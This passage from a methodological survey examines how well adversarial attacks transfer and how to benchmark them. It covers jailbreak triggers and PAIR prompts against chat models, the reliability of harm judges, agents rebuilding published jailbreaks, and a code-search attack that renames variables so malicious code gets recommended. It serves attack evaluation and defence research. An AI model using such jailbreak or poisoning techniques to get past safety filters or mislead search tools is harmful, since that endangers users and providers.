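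Transfer was inconsistent, with some triggers working on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B but others failing on OpenChat-3.5-7B. The results were worst on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had used preference optimisation, training that rewards the answers people prefer. On one model from each family, the average increase was zero.

Meade and colleagues could still largely reproduce the original numbers. With the original setup, their success rates on four open models were similar to the published ones. They also found transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. However, the general claim about transfer did not replicate on a wider set of models.

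Triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about whether effective triggers transfer. Triggers optimised on Vicuna are a better test, because models of its kind proved easy to attack directly.

Results also varied between runs. Meade and colleagues optimised three triggers on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 together, and two of the three produced no harmful answers from either model. A paper that reported only the best trigger could give a much higher success rate than one that averaged all three. Meade and colleagues ask researchers to state how many runs they made. They do not rule out the existence of transferable triggers.

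*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) repeated the transfer test with 100 harmful requests. Prompts optimised on Vicuna with Zou and colleagues' method succeeded on 80% of the requests on Vicuna itself, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. With 100 requests, the GPT-3.5 figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. In both studies, these prompts transferred to GPT-3.5 but seldom to GPT-4. Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from larger chat models. If those included OpenAI's models, Vicuna would be an unusually close surrogate for GPT-3.5, and success on GPT-3.5 would be weak evidence of transfer to other targets.

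The scoring rule affects the reported transfer rate here, as it does for images. One transfer table in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model, as the fooling rate does. In the JailbreakBench test, this rule would raise the 47% success rate on GPT-3.5 to 59% (47 out of 80) if every prompt that worked on GPT-3.5 had also worked on Vicuna.

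Researchers have also looked for image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which used and extended the Prismatic suite of these models, reports a negative result. Transfer might have seemed more likely here than for text, because an attacker can adjust an image's pixels gradually, as with an ordinary classifier. The result is evidence that transferable images are hard to find with the methods tried, but a stronger attack could still find them.

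### Filters, patches and answers that don't repeat

Meade and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis because a company may have patched its model against known triggers without announcing it, and because outsiders don't know which filters and hidden instructions the company has added.

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had succeeded on 80% of requests on Vicuna, this time with a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. The success rate fell to 3%, though Vicuna's weights had not changed. A provider could quickly add a similar filter, and an outsider would see only that a published attack had stopped working.

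It is harder to show that a provider has patched its model. Chao and colleagues tested a popular handwritten jailbreak template that worked for 90% of requests to Vicuna and none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI probably patched its models against the template because of its popularity. But the template also failed on every request to Llama 2, an open model with fixed weights, so a model can resist it without a later patch. An earlier test of the template on the same OpenAI models would be better evidence.

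Another result from Chao and colleagues may show that a service returned different answers to the same prompts. The result concerns PAIR, which isn't a transfer attack because it queries its target while searching for a prompt. They saved PAIR's prompts for each model and resubmitted them with the filter in place.

| Model | PAIR, original test | Same prompts with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 69% | 69% |
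| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 17% |

The filter made little or no difference on two of the models, but the success rate on GPT-3.5 fell by 54 points. PAIR writes different prompts for each target, so the filter may have blocked more of those written for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may also have answered some prompts differently the second time. Chao and colleagues set every model to choose its most probable output, but commercial services can still vary from one run to the next. An attack that stops at its first success will keep some prompts that worked only by luck, and these will succeed less often when resubmitted. Resubmitting the prompts to GPT-3.5 without the filter would separate the two explanations.

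Publishing prompts can change the model being tested. Chao and colleagues shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publication, and they argue that developers can make models safer by training on such prompts. If a company does this, a later test of the same prompts measures the effect of that training, so a low score would not mean the original figure was wrong. New prompts generated by the same attack would better test whether the method still works.

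An open model can serve as a control. Suppose saved prompts still succeed on 80% of requests on the original copy of Vicuna, scored by the same judge, but succeed far less often than before on a commercial model. The prompts and the scoring are then unlikely to have caused the drop, which leaves a change in the service or random variation in its answers. Chao and colleagues name dated versions of both OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-Preview. The dated names help for as long as OpenAI offers those versions, but they don't describe any filters around the models.

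### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Researchers can score an attack on an image classifier by checking whether the output matches the label. Attacks on language models are harder to score, because a response may begin with a refusal and still give some of the requested information, or begin with an offer to help and contain nothing useful. Researchers therefore need a judge, usually a program or another language model, to decide which responses count as successes.

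Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 prompts and answers. Of these, 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak answers and agreed about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct label.

The published error rates imply that 110 of the 300 answers were harmful. They also let readers calculate how many answers each judge would have counted as successes.

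| Judge | Agreement with the human labels | Answers counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 222 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 147 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 126 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 123 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 119 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 60 |

The success rate on the same 300 answers is 37% by the human labels, 74% by the phrase search and 20% by Llama Guard. The phrase search, which Zou and colleagues used, counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". It wrongly counted 64% of the harmless answers as successes, while Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful ones.

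These error rates will vary between sets of answers. Llama-3-70B wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers in this comparison, yet it recorded no successes for PAIR on Llama 2. Plain refusals are presumably easier to judge than the harmless examples in the test set, which Chao and colleagues chose to be confusing. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 11.6% from every published success rate.

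Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as their main judge, so their low success rates could partly reflect harmful answers that it missed. Missed answers are unlikely to explain the zero success rate on Llama2-7B-Chat, though. Each set of three triggers produced 75 answers from that model. If Llama Guard has an independent 61% chance of missing each harmful answer, it would miss six in a row only about 5% of the time, so the triggers may have succeeded occasionally, but probably not often.

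The length of the answer matters too. Meade and colleagues stopped each answer after 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Chao and colleagues allowed 150. A model might begin with a warning and produce harmful content only after the 64th token.

A commercial judge can also change between tests. Llama-3-70B agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than GPT-4 did, and Chao and colleagues chose it because its weights are public. They also publish the models' answers along with the prompts. If a commercial model is withdrawn, outsiders can't repeat the attack, but they can still give the saved answers to another judge and see whether the success rate holds.

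### What official code adds when attacks are rebuilt

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much official code helps in rebuilding an attack. Their system uses AI agents to read a paper, write a working version of its attack and check the result. For five attacks, they compared a version built from the paper alone with one built from the paper and its official repository. The agents read the official code but did not run it.

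The third column below is the success rate with the repository minus the gain that Fang and colleagues report for it.

| Attack | Published | Rebuilt from the paper alone | Rebuilt with the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

The repository raised the success rate of all five attacks. Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 19.8 points, although the five individual gains average 20.8. They attribute the improvement mainly to small details that the papers leave out, such as default settings and the required answer format.

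For every attack except GTA, the version built from the paper alone came closer to the published success rate than the version built with the repository. With the repository, SATA-MLM went from 15 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Fang and colleagues say their version retries more effectively than the original, so some of the excess may come from their own improvements. Running the official code unchanged would show whether it still gives the published result.

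The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the repository's benefit. Fang and colleagues picked the five partly because some of them had beaten their published success rates by the widest margins when rebuilt with the repository. The agents' performance also varies. In a separate test, replacing the planning model cut GTA's success rate from 100% to 46%, a larger drop than the 48.6 points lost by withholding the repository. Rebuilding each attack several times independently, with and without the repository, would show how much of the difference comes from the agents.

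Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks. Their success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, but large differences in both directions offset each other in that average. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. In some comparisons the judge also changed, because GPT-4o replaced the human judges used in three of the original papers.

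Six attacks whose first versions had fallen more than 10 points short went through a second pass, in which another agent looked for the cause and made corrections. Five of the six improved. According to the text, the average shortfall fell from 16.2 to 7.6 points, but the success rates in the paper's main table give a remaining shortfall of 5.7 points. The paper does not explain the difference.

The second pass suggests that coding errors caused part of the shortfall, but its design favours improvement. The system kept a revised version only if its success rate was at least as high as before. Even if the corrections did nothing, keeping the better of two noisy measurements would tend to reduce the gap. The system also never revisited attacks that had scored far above their published rates, which helped bring the overall average close to zero. Two of the six attacks had no usable official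 repository, so the second pass also doesn't cleanly test how much access to code helps.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with GPT-4o judging every answer. On GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The best type of attack also depended on the target model. Attacks that refine a prompt using the target's answers averaged 71.5% on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variants. On GPT-5.1, the refining attacks averaged only 26.8%, while the random-variant attacks averaged 50.9%. A ranking of attacks on one commercial model may therefore not hold for its successor, even with the same code and judge.

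The system ran each attack afresh against each model, so these results don't measure transfer in the sense used for images. The paper classifies none of the five attacks in the repository comparison, or of the six in the second pass, as a transfer attack, and none optimises a prompt on a surrogate and then submits it to a different target. Some generate a prompt without optimising it on any model, and others try variants on the target or use its answers to improve the prompt.

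Fang and colleagues also excluded attacks that need a model's gradients, including the one by Zou and colleagues. Their test therefore can't show how much official code would help someone rebuild a gradient-based transfer attack, where the paper may omit a loss function, a step size or a set of weights. Researchers could run a comparable test by rebuilding VMI once from its paper alone and once with its repository, then running both versions on the same surrogate and target weights.

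## Rules for benchmarking attacks and releasing code

The groups that measured these effects also proposed rules to prevent them. The rules largely overlap, but they conflict over which baseline a new attack should be compared with, how to equalise effort and which summary score to report. Researchers also disagree over whether to publish attack code at all.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the broadest set of rules in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). The paper surveys 164 attacks on closed image classifiers, including attacks that query the target.

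| Proposed by | Rule | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Use each target's own preprocessing | Overstated success rates |
| Li and colleagues | Give the baseline the same transformations and number of gradients | Crediting a new idea with the effect of averaging |
| Li and colleagues | Test each method on top of a strong optimiser | Gains that disappear when the base attack improves |
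| Zhao and colleagues | Plot success against the number of steps | Stopping an attack too early or too late |
| Zhao and colleagues | Use equal settings for attacks of the same category | Mistaking extra image copies for a better idea |
| Zhao and colleagues | Measure visibility in several ways | Gaining transfer through more visible changes |
| Wang and colleagues | Compare attacks within a category, on varied targets and defences | Beating only weak or unrelated baselines |
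| Brau and colleagues | Vary the surrogate pool, include robust targets and add baselines without query feedback | Crediting queries with the effect of a well-matched pool |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Use a small budget and images that every model classifies correctly | Counting image damage and ordinary errors as transfer |
| Suya and colleagues | Compare attackers with the same knowledge and the same run time | Beating a baseline that had less information or time |

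Other groups have adopted the visibility rule least. With the same budget of 16/255, one attack may change most pixels by the full amount and another only a few. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks on five measures of visible difference and found that almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD at the same budget. Some of the transfer attacks' advantage over PGD may therefore come from using more of the budget.

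### Comparing attackers with the same knowledge

Suya and colleagues argue that comparing attacks means little unless the attackers have the same knowledge, which they describe along four dimensions. The first is whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input. The second is whether the target returns only its top label, confidence scores for its top k labels, or scores for every class. The third is whether the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all. The fourth is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

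An attacker who can't query gets no feedback, so the first two dimensions give four possibilities. Combining these with three levels of overlap and two amounts of data gives 24 settings. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including every setting in which the attacker has plenty of data that resemble the target's only partly or not at all. They consider this common in practice, since anyone can collect many roughly similar images from the internet.

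Downloaded surrogates need special treatment because the attacker benefits from training data without holding any. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker as having no data, but judge overlap by the data the surrogate was trained on. Most image experiments in the earlier sections, except those on Google Cloud Vision, therefore share one setting, with no queries and complete overlap, since the surrogate and target were trained on the same dataset. Suya and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the overlap greatly weakened attacks, so success rates from this setting are a poor guide to attacks on a service with private training data.

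Extra information makes stronger attacks possible, so if a new attack uses information that its baseline lacks, its lead may come from the information instead of the method. The remedy is to adapt the baseline in the simplest sensible way to use the same information.

Suya and colleagues tested this on ODS-RGF, an attack that queries the target and uses surrogates to choose which changes to try. Its inventors had compared it with Square Attack, which queries the target without surrogates. Suya and colleagues built a hybrid that first runs a transfer attack on the same four surrogates as ODS-RGF, then runs Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer.

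| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid | yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as Square Attack, but the hybrid, which runs Square Attack only on images where transfer fails, needs less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. The hybrid's 117 queries are about 5% of Square Attack's 2,317, so if the remaining images took Square Attack's usual number of queries, transfer alone must have succeeded on about 95% of images. The original comparison mostly measured the benefit of having surrogate models.

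An attack should also beat methods that need less information than it does. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targets that return a confidence score only for the top label. In a targeted test with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat NES, the previous best attack for that setting, a result that would look like a large advance on its own. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat the adapted attack at most query counts.

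Transfer attacks should be compared with baselines that have equal knowledge, but some comparisons break this rule. MI-FGSM needs only a downloaded surrogate, while LGV and MBA also need suitable training images because they retrain the surrogate. A baseline with equal knowledge would also use those images, for instance by fine-tuning the surrogate in the ordinary way and attacking several saved copies.

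The rule's weak point is the word "simplest", because researchers have to decide how to adapt a baseline and a critic can usually think of a better adaptation. The hybrid is persuasive because it only combines two existing steps. An elaborate adaptation would amount to a new attack, so its success would be weaker evidence about the original comparison.

### Equal run time or equal gradients

Li and colleagues equalise the number of gradients for attacks that average over several copies of an image, and Wang and colleagues equalise the number of steps. Suya and colleagues reject step counts as a measure because an attacker cares about time and money. They ran eleven attacks on a targeted task, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images.

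The change reversed one ranking. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI's random resizing, was slightly behind SMI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps. But it was nearly twice as fast, so it was ahead when both ran for the same amount of time. With enough steps, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, still in less time than 40 steps of Admix.

Run time depends on the graphics processor, the batch size and how well the code is written, so another laboratory can't reproduce it exactly. Gradient counts carry over between machines but leave out other computation, such as training a generator. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of measure have limitations. Reporting both takes one extra line in a table and lets readers see whether a faster attack needs less computation or just has better code.

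Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against steps, but such a plot can also mislead if researchers use it to pick the best point. In tests by Suya and colleagues, attacks fooled the surrogate on every image almost immediately, while success on the target continued to rise. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogate kept increasing, so the attacker had no sign of the peak.

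Papers should choose a transfer attack's step count by testing on models other than the target. If an attack succeeds on 40% of images after 10 steps and on 31% after 100, a paper that plots the curve and then reports 40% has used the target's outputs to choose when to stop, which a transfer attacker can't do. After choosing the step count on other models, the paper can show the whole curve for the target and mark the chosen point.

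### Within one category or on top of a strong attack

Wang and colleagues compare each attack mainly with others in its category and exclude combinations across categories from their benchmark. They object, for example, that several papers compared input transformations with gradient-based attacks, which usually transfer less well. Li and colleagues instead want a method tested on top of an optimiser that already combines several kinds of technique.

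Wang and colleagues also add most methods to a common base, MI-FGSM, so the two positions differ on how strong that base should be. NAA looked like a large advance on a weak base but added nothing to a strong one, so a test on MI-FGSM alone can't show whether a method is worth adding to what attackers already have.

The result of a within-category comparison also depends on whose categories are used. Wang and colleagues use six, Zhao and colleagues five and Li and colleagues four, and they classify some attacks differently. Wang and colleagues treat variance tuning as a gradient-based attack, so its natural baseline is MI-FGSM, and variance tuning beats it. Zhao and colleagues treat variance tuning as an input transformation because it averages over noisy copies. That makes DI the natural baseline, and DI beats variance tuning when both use the same number of copies. Researchers proposing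 an attack could therefore satisfy the rule by choosing the classification that favours it.

A strong base, however, goes out of date. Li and colleagues assembled theirs in 2023 from then-public techniques, and later transformations such as L2T and OPS may now make a better one. Updating the base keeps the test demanding, but new results are then no longer comparable with older ones.

Comparing a new transformation with others in its category can show whether it is a good replacement for an old one, which is why Zhao and colleagues recommend examining attacks within their category before combining them. Adding it to a strong base can show whether it still helps when other techniques are already present. A paper that claims to improve the state of the art needs the test on a strong base, while one that claims only to explain or simplify an existing technique may need just the comparison within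 a category.

### Averages, worst cases and tuning to the benchmark

Li and colleagues publish three summary scores for each attack. They average the targets' accuracy for each surrogate, then report the mean, highest and lowest of those averages. The "worst" score is the highest average, because high accuracy is a bad outcome for the attacker.

A defender should look at the lowest accuracy, since a capable attacker would choose the best surrogate. Even that score is an average over targets, so it may hide a target that fails almost completely. These scores can also mislead when an attack works only on some surrogates. PNA has the best "worst" score, 31.50%, but that covers four transformers and leaves out Inception-v3, the surrogate that gave the strong optimiser its worst result.

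None of these scores measures how many images at least one attack can alter to fool a particular model. Suppose three attacks each fool the model on 300 of 1,000 images. An attacker who tries all three will fool it on 30% of the images if the attacks succeed on the same 300, and on 90% if they succeed on entirely different ones. The average success rate is 30% in both cases, so the model's owner needs the result of each attack on each image. Yu and colleagues' all-18-models score is a worst case for the attacker and of little use to this defender.

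A fixed protocol makes scores from different papers comparable, but it also lets researchers adjust an attack until it does well on the protocol's images and targets. Li and colleagues' fifteen additional targets are a partial safeguard. A stronger one would be to freeze the code and settings, then test on newly drawn images and on models released afterwards, which the attack's inventors couldn't have tuned to. Papers could report results on both the fixed benchmark and the new test, and a large gap between them would suggest tuning.

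### What recent papers use

Recent papers don't share one protocol. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues uses the older one, with the 2017 competition images. Fenaux and colleagues, also in 2026, take their budgets and their 5,000 ImageNet images from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reject a budget of 16/255 for their main test but call it common, which suggests that the older protocol dominates.

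The public collections have had a clearer influence. Fenaux and colleagues chose their nine attacks to cover the six categories of the TransferAttack collection and considered only attacks with working public code. They had to drop nine of their 190 models because at least one attack would not run on them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also cite TransferAttack, and they release their own code.

The new rules also conflict in practice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues allow only one surrogate at a time and exclude ensemble attacks to keep the comparison fair, whereas TransferBench was built to study ensembles. Fenaux and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for using only undefended surrogates, which they estimate can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. These few papers mostly evaluate attacks or defences instead of proposing attacks, so the researchers who wrote them are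 probably more interested in protocols than those who write typical attack papers.

Conferences have encouraged authors to release code more often than they have required it. Under the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, authors could answer "no" to the question about code, and reviewers could not reject a paper for that alone unless code was central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. Security conferences such as USENIX Security run artifact evaluations, in which volunteers try to run the code from accepted papers. The conferences award separate badges for code that is available, code that works and code that reproduces the main results, though reproducing the results doesn't show that the baseline was fair.

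### The dispute over releasing attack code

The main argument for open code is that outsiders have used it to find errors and unfair comparisons they would not have found from the papers alone. Defenders also need working attacks to test their models. For image classifiers, one more release adds little risk, since more than a hundred transfer attacks are already public.

The argument against releasing code is stronger when an attack is new and works on systems in use. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tools that help programmers find existing code. These tools turn a question and each piece of code into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the code whose embedding is most similar to the question's. The attack renames variables and functions in an unrelated piece of code until it looks relevant, without changing what the code does.

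It chooses the new names with gradients from a small open model, CodeT5+. In one example, the question is "fastest way to load data" and the code writes a table to a file. Renaming raised their similarity score from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+ and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger. The paper also reports transfer to closed systems, including Voyage-code-3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. An attacker could plant malicious code in a public repository and wait for a search tool to recommend it. Because changes in similarity on the small model correlate closely with changes on the target models, the attacker could estimate the chance of success in advance.

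Keeping the program for such an attack private would delay misuse more than prevent it, and would make the published figures harder to check. It would remove a ready-made tool, which matters because Suya and colleagues point to evidence that real attackers prefer cheap methods that are easy to automate. But the paper gives the formula for choosing names, the surrogate and the number of rounds, which is five. A competent programmer could probably rebuild the method from those details, and the AI agents in the previous section rebuilt many language-model attacks from published descriptions.

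Fenaux and colleagues give a more formal account of when secrecy helps. In their zero-sum game, a defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model, and an attacker chooses whether to build examples on a defended surrogate. The defender's payoff is the model's accuracy under attack, and the attacker's is its error rate. They compare a Nash game, in which neither side knows the other's choice, with a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker sees the defender's choice before making their own.

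The following accuracies are invented to show how the game works.

| | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended target | 30% | 70% |
| Defended target | 65% | 55% |

If the attacker knows the defender's choice, an undefended target keeps 30% accuracy and a defended one 55%, so the defender should choose the defended model. If the choice is secret, the defender can raise expected accuracy by three points, to 58%, by picking at random and using the defended model 80% of the time. Expected accuracy is the same whether the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 65 = 58%) or a defended one (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 55 = 58%).

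Secrecy doesn't always help. If the 70% in the table were 50%, the defended model would do better against both surrogates, so the defender would always deploy it. The attacker could work that out and would learn nothing from an announcement. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' conclusion that disclosure only sometimes harms security.

Their result doesn't settle the dispute over attack code, because the secret in their game is the defender's choice of model. Publishing an attack gives information to both sides, and the defender may use it to choose a better defence. Fenaux and colleagues also needed public attacks and public models to measure the payoffs.

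### What each kind of release lets others check

Researchers who don't want to publish everything can send code on request or publish only the saved adversarial examples.

| Check | Full release | Release on request | Saved examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the perturbations within the budget? | yes | if the authors agree | yes |
| Does the success rate hold on the named target? | yes | if the authors agree | yes, if the target is available |
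| Do the same examples fool other targets? | yes | if the authors agree | yes |
| Does the code match the described method? | yes | if the authors agree | no |
| Does the attack work on new images or surrogates? | yes | if the authors agree | no |
| Did the baseline get equal gradients and steps? | yes, with the configuration | if the authors agree | no |

Release on request can give a trusted group everything it needs, but the authors decide who qualifies and could refuse competitors, who have the strongest motive to look for mistakes. It also depends on someone answering requests years later. As the ATTA case shows, an outsider can do little when an email goes unanswered. A conference could reduce both problems by having its artifact reviewers run restricted code in confidence and publish their findings.

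Saved examples are a good compromise for images. An altered photograph of a dog causes a model to misclassify only that photograph, so publishing it gives attackers little help and still lets others check the headline figure. Saved examples work less well for language models and code search, where a prompt or renamed program may be usable without changes and can be more dangerous than a description of the method. Authors could send such examples to the affected companies first, as Chao and colleagues did with their jailbreak prompts.

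### A reporting record for one experiment

The record below is an illustration in which Attack X, its paper, and every count and result are invented. The paper claims that X transfers better than plain averaging over noisy copies of the image.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | No queries; one downloaded surrogate trained on the same dataset as the targets; no other training data |
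| Surrogate | ResNet-50, torchvision `IMAGENET1K_V1`, file checksum in the repository |
| Targets | VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, torchvision `IMAGENET1K_V1`; one ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, file checksum in the repository |
| Images | 2,000 drawn at random from the 24,310 validation images that all four models classify correctly; filenames published |
| Budget and steps | Largest pixel change 8/255; 20 steps of 1/255, clipped after every step; no random start; last image kept |
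| Loss and momentum | Cross-entropy; decay factor 1.0; gradient normalised separately for each image |
| Effort | Both attacks use 10 copies per step, or 200 gradients per image; 31 minutes for X and 28 for the baseline on the same graphics processor |
| Tuning | Five noise levels tried for each attack on 500 other images, with DenseNet-121 and Swin-T as targets; step count chosen in the same test |
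| Image handling | Rounded to the nearest whole number and saved as PNG at 224 × 224; each target then resizes to 256 × 256 and crops to 224 × 224 |
| Scoring | Wrong answers as a share of all 2,000 images; surrogate reported separately |
| Random seeds | 0 to 4, with separate random draws for each image; main results from seed 0 |
| Software | Repository version, library versions and configuration file archived together |
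| Released | Code, outcomes for every image, and both sets of adversarial images from seed 0 (about 600 megabytes before compression) |

The main results can then fit in a small table. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the images on which only one of the two attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attack X | Plain averaging | Only X / only baseline | Difference in points |
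|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 / 1 | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |
| VGG-16 | 61.4% | 60.9% | 96 / 86 | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) |
| ViT-B/16 | 14.2% | 11.1% | 130 / 68 | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.5) |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 6 / 4 | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |

Across the five seeds, the difference on ViT-B/16 ranged from 2.6 to 3.5 points. These results would support a claim that X helps against this transformer when the surrogate is this ResNet-50, but not a general claim of better transfer, because the intervals for the other two targets include zero. A reader who doubted the ViT-B/16 result could first check the saved images and then rerun the attack with another surrogate.
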